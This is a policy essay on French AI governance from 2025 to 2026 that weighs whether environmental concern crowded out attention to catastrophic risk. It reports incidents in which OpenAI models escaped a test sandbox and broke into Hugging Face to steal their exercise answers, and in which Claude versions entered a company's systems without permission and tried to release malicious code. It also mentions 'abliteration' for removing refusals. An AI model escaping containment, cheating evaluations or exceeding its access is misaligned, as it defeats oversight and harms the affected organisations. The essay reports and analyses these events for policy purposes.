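A government document, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), calls INESIA a first in Europe. At most, it was the first in the European Union, since Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after setting aside an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. The French document presents INESIA as a way to create trust, alongside "AI cafés" where the public could discuss the technology. Ministers were treating safety testing partly as a way to get more people to use AI.

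### The campaigners

Outside government, a few small organisations worked on catastrophic risk. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. SaferAI, another French group, assesses how AI companies manage risk. Pause IA, the French branch of an international movement, wants to halt the development of more powerful systems.

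Pause IA called a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the organisers demanded an international treaty to stop the AI race. That month, CeSIA complained mainly that governments and companies had not agreed on limits to risk. Neither the treaty demand nor CeSIA's main complaint was about energy or water.

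A treaty that stopped companies from training ever larger models would also slow the growth of AI's footprint. Supporters of Pause IA and the Marseille campaigners who wanted a moratorium on large data centres could therefore back some of the same measures for different reasons. They would disagree about others. A rule favouring efficient chips would please people concerned about electricity but could worry those who fear powerful AI, because such chips make large training runs cheaper.

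### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit in the international series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers chose "people, planet and progress" as its themes and divided the work among seven groups. One group dealt with safe and trusted AI, and another with resilience, innovation and efficiency. The other five covered skills, inclusion, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

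India's summit, like the one in Paris a year earlier, covered both safety and resource use, but neither dominated the programme. India, like France and unlike Britain at Bletchley, was more interested in who would benefit from AI.

### What Parliament asked in April

On 2 April 2026, OPECST, the parliamentary science office, held a public hearing on where AI was going. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Où va l'IA* (2026), record a change of tone since the office's 2024 report. The office's president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, told colleagues that some developments were arriving faster than they had imagined.

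Alexandre Sabatou, one of the 2024 rapporteurs, recalled that during that inquiry Yann LeCun had expected progress to slow, while Yoshua Bengio had thought that artificial general intelligence could come very soon. Sabatou now said that most tests showed exponential progress. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy director for science, said that in mathematics AI had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher in a year.

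The 2024 report argued that existential risk was improbable, partly because general AI was uncertain and distant. By April 2026, three months before the incidents that French ministers later cited, the office was hearing evidence against the claim that general AI was distant.

Gerbeau also said AI agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He called evaluating models' safety a very open subject and said the field was still far from offering proper guarantees. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on the office's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible. He said this question made the AI safety work that another witness, Grimonpont, was due to present very important.

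In the first of the two round tables, three members of Parliament asked about energy and none asked about loss of control, even though Gerbeau had mentioned it. They may have been waiting for Grimonpont's evidence, but energy was the risk they raised without prompting.

### Is frugal AI an excuse?

Sabatou, of the National Rally, told the researchers that he understood the ecological case for frugal AI, but asked whether it wasn't also an excuse for the gap between French or European investment and the enormous sums spent in America.

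All five who answered defended frugality, but they gave different reasons:

- Patrick Pérez, head of the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, argued that robots, vehicles and devices for disabled people need small models because they can't depend on a distant data centre.
- Jean Ponce, a computer vision researcher, found it scientifically unattractive to build intelligence by imitating huge numbers of examples.
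- Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, said that a specialised model could be small and would also be less likely to invent answers.
- Gerbeau began with the energy limits of a finite world, then argued that centuries of accumulated knowledge could produce cleverer methods than brute force.
- Chatila pointed out that a human brain reasons on a few tens of watts.

Nobody asked in response whether a given task needs AI, the first condition in AFNOR's definition of a frugal service. Gerbeau also saw frugality as a way to gain independence. He said one Inria team's algorithms might let robots run on ordinary processors, at a hundredth of the cost and without relying on graphics chips.

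Simon answered that a model first needs as many examples as possible to learn language, and that this stage "cannot be frugal". Engineers can then use the large model to train a smaller one for a particular job, a technique called distillation. If he is right, many small models will depend on somebody having built a large one. This is a difficulty for the French position, because a country could specialise in frugal AI and still rely on the companies whose largest models worry safety researchers.

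Pérez said investment in data centres showed that large general models were not on course to shrink. He hoped that AI would save energy elsewhere, but Gerbeau said researchers could not yet calculate the net effect on energy use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, models built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, which had run the Frugal AI Challenge with the French ecology ministry. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that between 9 and 13 July the models got round the protections meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the platform to steal the answers to their exercise.

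Barrot describes a second series of incidents, in which several versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. They too were supposed to have no internet access.

By September, warnings from inside AI companies were reaching the French public. On 14 September, Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported that AI makers were calling for a slowdown. The same day, the parliamentary television channel Public Sénat aired a debate on whether AI really threatened humanity. The introduction to the programme, *Sens Public du 14 septembre 2026* (2026), quotes a research leader at Anthropic who put the probability that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He had spoken out after a colleague's very public resignation.

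The channel questioned the warning and asked what economic and political interests lay behind such alerts. Its guests were a philosophy journalist, the head of an institute on digital sovereignty, and an essayist who advises the Senate; none appeared as a safety researcher. Even so, discussion of the subject had changed since 2024, when Senator Narassiguin presented existential risk to her colleagues mainly through Elon Musk's opinions.

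### France at the United Nations

On 21 September the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration that the most advanced AI must remain under human control. The president of the European Commission and the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, joined it. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluation and more openness from companies. They also proposed studying an international supervisory mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

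France did not sign, and neither did Britain, Japan, India, the United States or China. The senators presented their report on AI's environmental footprint the same day, as Carbonnet reported, but the timing alone does not show that environmental concerns displaced catastrophic risk. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warns that declining to sign a text is different from opposing it, and the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented.

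Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on what AI means for international peace and security. Barrot called in the heads of three companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI came to New York, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely. It was the first time the Council had summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

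Barrot said he called the meeting because serious accidents had happened even though the companies had promised to secure their models better. He said the accidents showed that models could act outside the limits their designers had set, which made them "a very real threat". He also said it would be naive to suppose governments knew of every incident. He described the meeting as the first step in a long but irreversible effort to regulate AI internationally.

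The language is far from that of the 2024 commission, whose members thought such prospects might never materialise. Barrot was reasoning from what existing models had already done, so he did not need to settle whether AI would ever surpass people at everything.

On 14 October, President Macron held a defence council, a meeting with senior ministers and military chiefs, devoted entirely to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, contrasts this with the state of French law. Companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline.

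### What the Paris Call commits people to

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, about 50 people joined Macron's meeting at the Élysée, in person or by video. They included heads of government, researchers, and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens by describing safe, useful and widely available advanced AI as a shared interest. Its stated aim is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which keeps the link between safety and wider use that ministers had made when they launched INESIA.

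The full text has three main commitments.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and methods.

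**Responsibility.** Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control, even during training or internal use. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

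The signatories want rapid warning systems and a common way to classify serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

The promise about internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that applied only to products on the market would not have covered them.

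One paragraph deals with open-weight models, which people can download and alter. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. The text doesn't explain how to do both. This question is especially difficult for two signatories, Mistral and Hugging Face, because they distribute open models.

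### Macron's summary and the wording

Macron announced three priorities: better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He said that AI's rapid progress poses "real risks to our collective security" (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026).

His priorities match the three commitments, but his summary is firmer than the text. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing arrangements. On alerts, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The promise to obey national safety standards has little effect in a country without such standards.

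Macron also wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

CeSIA objected that the declaration would not constrain its signatories because it set no shared limits on risk. A comparison with the 2024 Seoul summit supports this criticism. Companies there promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold they had chosen themselves. The Paris signatories promise to have an off switch but do not say when they would have to use it.

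Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) is more favourable to the Call. If developers publish comparable results, an authority can compare laboratories and follow a risk from one version of a model to the next. But the Call has no timetable or penalties, and it does not specify how outside experts would get access to models. Technomedia suggests judging it by what happens when an independent evaluator finds a danger before a launch, and by who can then make the developer wait.

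The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out standardised tests and report serious incidents. The Paris Call is mainly an attempt to spread similar practices to countries where the Act does not apply.

### Who signed

It is surprisingly hard to establish who signed. Three lists appeared within two days, while the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

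The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, along with Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The four civil society signatories are SaferAI, Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, AI Safety Connect, and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

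| List | States | Companies | Civil society | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | 6 | 10 | 4 | Absent |
| Government.nl, 10 November | 9 | 9 | None given | Present |
| Élysée list, according to Technomedia, 10 November | 12 | 10 | 7 | Absent |

The Dutch government's list adds Sierra Leone, Britain and Japan, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Technomedia reports that Britain and Japan attended but were missing from the Élysée's list, which included Kenya. The French presidency hosted the meeting, so its list deserves more weight, but Britain's position remains unclear. This matters because Britain started the summit series and refused to sign France's declaration in 2025.

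The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification", meaning checks that signatories do what they promised. Neither version sets up a system for these checks.

### The environment in the Paris Call

The declaration does not mention energy, water, minerals, emissions or climate. The word "environment" appears once, in a phrase about conditions favourable to research and innovation, and "ecosystem" refers to the AI industry. French officials had put sustainability in the title of the February 2025 leaders' declaration and given safety one paragraph, but the text they produced in November 2026 is entirely about safety and security.

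They also listed earlier efforts that the new text builds on, including Japan's Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments, a meeting on AI during France's G7 presidency, the Security Council session and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is almost certainly the Finnish declaration that France had not signed. The list does not include France's own AI summit.

None of this proves that France had abandoned its environmental aims. A declaration on safety can leave out energy because its subject is narrower, just as AFNOR's specification left out loss of control. The Coalition for Sustainable AI was still running, and two of its members, Mistral and Hugging Face, also signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call too, but they were not founding partners of the coalition.

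### The reasons French officials gave

Barrot named the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic as the reason for the Security Council meeting. Macron explained the Paris Call by writing that AI was advancing very fast and that people had "already seen" that this brought real risks, but he did not specify which events he meant.

France had just accused Iran of an October cyberattack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 supermarkets and other retail sites, which Barrot called the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. Open Magazine reports this separately from the AI meeting and does not say that the attackers used AI, so its report does not show that the attack was a cause of the Paris Call.

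The laboratories' warnings clearly prompted the September television debate, but Barrot said he called the Security Council meeting because of what the models had done. He did not say that the warnings had persuaded him, that new research on AI's environmental footprint had reassured him, or that France had previously neglected safety because of the environment.

### Ecologists and existential risk

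In October 2026 David Cormand, a French Green member of the European Parliament, said in a television debate that there was "an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy". Public Sénat's *Face au développement de l'IA, l'Europe est-elle trop prudente ?* (2026) introduces the debate by mentioning AIs that escape and colonise websites, and the hacking of the Australian government. *IA : « il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation »* (Poussart, 2026) adds the growing power of American and Chinese technology companies over states.

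Cormand's phrase is broader than the usual meaning of existential risk, since a democracy could collapse without humanity dying out. It is also closer to ecologists' long-standing concern about who holds power over technology. Even so, a Green politician was now using the language of catastrophe for something other than AI's use of resources.

At the April hearing, the ecologist senator Daniel Salmon had asked about the electricity and materials that digital technology uses, including the phones and computers people keep replacing. He then asked what would become of human beings if AI did so many of their tasks, and how this would affect their brains. Both politicians' concerns about AI went well beyond its footprint, though two people can't represent the whole ecologist movement.

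### The 2027 presidential election

France will elect a new president in spring 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. His successor will decide how much effort France puts into the Paris Call.

In early December 2026, the candidates' positions on AI were mostly about work and economic power. Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed on preparing France for the economic and social upheaval AI would bring. They disagreed on how to achieve technological sovereignty (the ability to use and develop AI without depending on foreign powers) and on Europe's role in it. Euronews' summary of the main points of agreement and conflict mentions neither catastrophic risk nor the environmental footprint of AI.

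A candidate concerned with sovereignty could want France to have its own frontier models, which would require more data centres and electricity and give French regulators more dangerous systems to supervise at home. Another might promote small models that need fewer foreign chips, as Gerbeau had suggested to Parliament.

Some campaigners want a citizens' convention on AI rather than leaving the choice to the candidates. The collective IA Réveillons-nous ("AI, let's wake up") called for one on 4 December at a press conference in a Paris theatre. La Brèche (2026) reports that the collective's founder, the musician Laura Operti, said she was distressed to discover that a client had hired her to play music generated by AI. She refused the job. People from other professions described similar upheavals in their work.

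The collective has launched a petition to the CESE, the council whose environment committee wrote the 2024 opinion on AI's footprint. The CESE must consider a petition only if it gets 150,000 signatures. The collective wants the same format as the Citizens' Climate Convention, which demanded a moratorium on 5G in 2020. This time, however, the campaign began over people's livelihoods.

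## Whether environmental concern displaced catastrophic risk

The IA Réveillons-nous petition mainly expresses concern about its backers' work. Other issues therefore competed with AI's footprint and catastrophic risk for attention in France, which makes it harder to test whether environmental concern displaced concern about catastrophic risk.

The displacement claim is that attention to AI's environmental footprint caused France to pay less attention to catastrophic risk. If so, France would have done more about catastrophic risk had it cared less about AI's use of electricity, water and metals. Showing that France did a lot about the footprint and little about catastrophic risk would not prove this, because a third factor could have produced both results.

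The claim could hold for public attention, for official agendas, or for money and staff. Each version predicts something different:

- If the footprint crowded out catastrophe in people's minds, French people who grew more worried about AI's energy use would grow less worried about losing control of it. Headlines about data centres would have the same effect in an experiment.
- If it happened on official agendas, drafts and minutes would show officials cutting safety items to make room for environmental ones. Safety would shrink as the environment grew, and recover once the environment had gone.
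- If it happened with money and staff, budgets would show ministries moving funds or people from safety testing to footprint studies, or turning down safety projects because frugal AI had used up the money.

One version of the displacement claim can be true even if the others are false. For example, a minister can drop a subject from a summit's agenda while the public still worries about it.

### The rival explanations

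In June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, Ifri published *Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024), a study of the stories that companies, governments and campaigners tell about AI. Pajot, who had worked on digital issues in the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff, describes a "race for sovereignty" among governments that fear economic decline and want national companies that can compete with American and Chinese ones. Macron spoke of "French genius" when promoting start-ups such as Mistral and Hugging Face, and called the need for French-language models a "civilisational challenge".

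People who hold this view argue that a country without strong AI companies will end up depending on foreign ones, whatever rules it writes. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint position on the EU's AI Act. Critics accused the French and German governments of trying to weaken the law. Pajot thought the three governments saw regulation as a possible obstacle to their companies and as a way to assert their sovereignty. France was therefore resisting some rules for advanced AI more than a year before the Paris summit, for reasons unrelated to energy.

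Another explanation is scientific doubt, and the doubters thought they were following the evidence. Pajot called the singularity a myth and thought a new "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, was possible. He did call concern about biological and chemical weapons legitimate and wanted more research, but he pointed out that early studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had found no large increase in what an attacker could do, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory.

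Much of this doubt now looks mistaken. The AI winter did not come, and by April 2026 researchers were telling Parliament about very rapid progress. But the doubt can still explain what officials did at the time. An official who expected progress to stall had little reason to prepare for loss of control, with or without an environmental agenda.

Critics of the 2024 commission pointed instead to France's lack of safety specialists. France had few people in positions like those Pajot's study describes in Washington, where an organisation close to the AI industry had reportedly funded a network of advisers in Congress, and the new AI safety institute had appointed the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Pajot presents this as lobbying by people preoccupied with the distant future, though a safety researcher would say that experts were at last reaching the government.

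The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues against drawing a sharp line between that and other harms. On a broader definition, the national testing laboratory LNE was already doing safety work when it tested AI systems for reliability, though this would not have done much to reduce catastrophic risk.

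Finally, the organisers of the Paris summit wanted a wide agenda that covered jobs, culture and competition as well as safety. Eight months before the summit, Pajot expected France to make it more inclusive, broaden its themes, and balance safety with support for entrepreneurs. He did not mention the environment among these aims, although his study has a section on AI's footprint. A wide agenda leaves less room for each subject, including the environment.

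These explanations are compatible. A government that wants national AI champions will listen to scientists who say the dangers are remote, especially if it employs few people who disagree.

### The opposite complaint

In 2023 and 2024, many critics of the AI industry claimed the reverse, that talk of distant catastrophe was distracting governments from present harm. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

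Pajot made a French version of this argument and called the environment "the big loser" of the AI boom. He argued that American companies and investors wanted regulators to concentrate on long-term risks because this would leave the companies freer in the short term. He also found it incoherent that Elon Musk and Sam Altman warned about general AI while racing to build it. In his conclusion, he listed AI's energy use and carbon footprint among the urgent problems that more prominent stories drew attention away from.

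The study is a good guide to how an informed French analyst saw the debate, but some of its environmental evidence is poor. Pajot writes that a single prompt consumes 50 centilitres of water, about eleven times Mistral's later figure for a page-long reply. His charge that companies were acting strategically is also hard to test, because a company could sign the same open letter whether it sincerely feared catastrophe or was pretending.

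*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two steps. Critics claim that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and that these effects distract people from present harm. The paper questions both steps. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may have caused the fears as well. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected current harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

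ChatGPT led French officials to examine both AI's electricity use and its dangers more closely, so the two concerns had a common cause. More work on electricity use also does not automatically mean less work on catastrophic risk.

Not everyone accepts that people have to choose between short-term and long-term risks. A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), replied to *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. This is fair in principle, but the organiser of a two-day summit still has to leave some topics out.

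Pajot's complaint that the environment had lost out to catastrophic risk was mostly about Washington, Brussels and the international debate of 2023. It doesn't contradict the claim that environmental concern displaced catastrophic risk, which is about Paris. Ifri signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but this wasn't a formal change of position, because the opinions in the study were Pajot's alone.

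### The "finite pool of worry"

Psychologists have studied whether people have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. This "finite pool of worry" hypothesis goes back to work by Elke Weber in the 1990s.

Early studies gave some support to the idea that growing concern about one risk reduces concern about others. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews work on Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change and less concerned about politics. Other researchers found that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

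The pandemic was a better test because it suddenly gave people a major new worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

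But people talked about the climate much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same difference between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

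Environmental concern could more plausibly have crowded out catastrophic risk on French official agendas than in the public's fears, because summit programmes and ministers' diaries have a fixed number of hours. But attention may eventually affect worry too. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes a study in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk could make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If the same is true of AI, years of official reports about electricity could have made its footprint seem more serious, while catastrophe seemed less serious because officials seldom mentioned it.

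Evidence from 31 European countries, including France, suggests that other worries usually reduce concern for the environment. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) modelled survey answers from 2012 to 2019. Economic concern reduced environmental concern 60.6 per cent of the time, whereas environmental concern increased economic concern 61.7 per cent of the time. The paper placed the environment at the top of a "pyramid of worries", meaning that it is the concern other worries most often displace.

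On this evidence, environmental concern is unlikely to displace fear of catastrophe. But the survey asked people to name at most two important issues they were facing. Someone who added the cost of living might have had to drop the environment while worrying about it just as much, so the two-issue limit produced some of the crowding out. The model's estimates of influence are also based on how the answers rise and fall, which can't show that one worry reduced another.

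Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about the climate alone. Their own data come from a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 per cent were rather or very worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. War therefore doesn't rule out widespread concern about extreme weather, though a single survey can't show how worried respondents would have been in peacetime.

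The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that experiencing one man-made danger makes people more alert to others, which is the opposite of crowding out. David Cormand, the Green politician who spoke of an existential risk in October 2026, fits this theory better than the idea of a finite pool of worry.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct evidence about AI comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

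Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines at all. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

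The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

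The headlines made people more concerned about existential risk. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms would have fallen, but it fell in only one result. That decrease narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only increase in concern about immediate harm that remained significant after correction was in the first experiment. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

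This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present problems, but much weaker evidence about France. Hoes and Gilardi tested the opposite direction, whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harm. Marasco and colleagues found that worries can affect each other unequally, so a result in one direction may not hold in the other. There were no French participants. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not energy or water.

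The experiments also measured how individuals reacted to a single set of headlines, not what institutions do over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and leaves open whether distraction affects official agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms, including environmental ones.

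Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, which include the group that read only headlines about immediate harms. A researcher could use the data to check whether those headlines lowered concern about existential risk. That would test the French claim more closely, though it still wouldn't address AI's environmental footprint.

To test opinion in France properly, pollsters would need to ask the same people about both AI's footprint and catastrophic risk, and repeat the questions over time. The European survey that Marasco's team used covers France, but AI was not among the possible answers. A poll or consultation that asks people to choose between the two risks will make them look like rivals, even if most people worry about both. Separate ratings, like those Hoes and Gilardi used, avoid this problem.

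### Comparing the declarations

Official texts are a better source for agendas. The table records whether each one raises three specific subjects.

| Text | Loss of control | Biological or chemical danger | AI's own energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris leaders' statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes |
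| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows look like displacement, since each includes either energy or catastrophe, but not both. But ministers in Seoul covered all three subjects, and the organisers of the 2026 New Delhi summit included both energy and catastrophe among the subjects of their seven working groups. Governments could therefore address both in one process when they wanted to.

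The figures below are word counts from the two Paris texts, excluding titles and lists of signatories. They include compounds such as "fail-safe" and "cybersecurity", but not "safeguards". The Paris Call figures come from the version that Government.nl published.

| Term | Leaders' statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 6 | 7 |
| secure, security | 2 | 5 |
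| risk | 1 | 13 |
| control | 0 | 4 |
| incident | 0 | 4 |
| misuse | 0 | 1 |
| catastrophic, existential | 0 | 0 |
| sustainable | 5 | 0 |
| energy | 4 | 0 |
| planet | 2 | 0 |
| environment (in the ecological sense) | 1 | 0 |
| climate, water, carbon, emissions, minerals | 0 | 0 |

The two texts use "safe" and "safety" almost equally often, but in the 2025 text the words appear mostly in lists of good qualities or in references to earlier meetings. The texts differ mainly in their use of "risk", "control" and "incident", words the signatories needed to discuss particular dangers. The Paris Call never uses the word "catastrophic", although it deals with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

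The environment also took up little of the 2025 AI Action Summit statement. The passage on energy is 67 words long, the paragraph on safety 69, and the passage on the platform for public interest AI about 80, excluding its list of founding countries. The phrase "public interest" appears five times, more often than "energy", and "digital divides" appears three times. If anything took the place that safety had at Seoul, it was a mixture of access, innovation, jobs, development and energy.

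Drafts would be better evidence than finished texts, because they could show what negotiators removed and why. In the only public allegation about cuts to the 2025 statement, the blogger Zvi blames the American delegation, which is unlikely to have sought them to make room for environmental concerns.

### Money and staff

The CESE's 2024 proposal to concentrate public research money on frugal and environmental AI would have directly displaced research on catastrophic risk if the government had adopted it. Most of the environmental work France actually did was cheap. AFNOR's working group relied on contributors from outside organisations, and joining the Coalition for Sustainable AI costs nothing. Cancelling the frugal AI specification would therefore have freed very little money for safety research.

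Competition for staff is more plausible, since PEReN's small team may be needed for both energy and security tests. There is no public evidence that its energy tests for Arcep delayed any security work. Records of how PEReN divided its hours would show whether they did, but a broader answer would require staffing and spending figures from across the French institutions that work on each risk.

### What happened when safety rose in 2026

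Work on AI's environmental footprint did not visibly shrink when France turned to safety in autumn 2026, although it should have if environmental concern and fear of catastrophe draw on one fixed pool of attention. The senators presented their report on AI's footprint two days before France's meeting at the UN Security Council, and the Green IT association presented its own a week after. The draft European standard that grew out of AFNOR's work is dated November, the month of the Paris Call. The website that carried the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) still listed ecology, "the fight of the century", among the presidency's priorities, but this is weaker evidence because keeping a heading on a website takes no effort.

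However, reports take a long time to write, and much of this work began before the July incidents. The government has apparently not responded to the senators' report, and there has been no news about the Coalition's buying guide. These are small signs of a slowdown, but both could be ordinary delays. Budgets and work programmes for 2027 will be a better test than publications from 2026.

The turn to safety has a clearer cause in the behaviour of AI systems themselves. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to capable systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, and Barrot gave similar reasons to the Security Council two days later. Governments that had never emphasised AI's environmental footprint were reacting to the same kind of event as France, so France did not need to lose interest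 in the environment before acting on safety.

Spain and the United States also count against the displacement claim. Spain produced a standard for AI's environmental footprint that companies can certify against, and its leader joined the Finnish declaration before France had signed anything similar. The American government played down safety at the Paris summit, though it had no frugal AI agenda. Environmental concern therefore doesn't always lead a government to neglect safety, and governments can neglect safety without it, but it could still have contributed in France.

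A defender of the claim could reply that the 2026 incidents were alarming enough to draw attention despite competing concerns, and that environmental concern had displaced catastrophic risk earlier and on a smaller scale. Frugal AI was one of only three aims for the Paris summit, and without it the organisers might have chosen safety. But Macron used the summit to attract investors, so they might equally have chosen another business aim.

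It isn't possible to tell which of these explanations is right from France's history alone. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems became more capable, serious incidents occurred, American policy changed and French officials learned more about the subject. No otherwise identical country went through the same events without caring about AI's electricity use. Comparing many countries would help, especially if researchers measured environmental and safety work in the same way before and after July 2026.

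### A common cause in computing power

Some writers argue that present harms and existential risks are connected, so work on one can help with the other. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), harm from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. Emissions could be an example, if AI speeds up climate change and climate change makes other disasters more likely. This link is weak at present, because AI produces less than a thousandth of the world's emissions.

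Computing power is a stronger link. Training a larger model on more data takes more chips and electricity, and usually produces a more capable system, which may also be more dangerous. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore appeal both to Pause IA and to the Marseille campaigners.

The link weakens as technology improves. What a developer can achieve with a given amount of electricity depends roughly on

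electricity × calculations per unit of electricity × efficiency of the training method.

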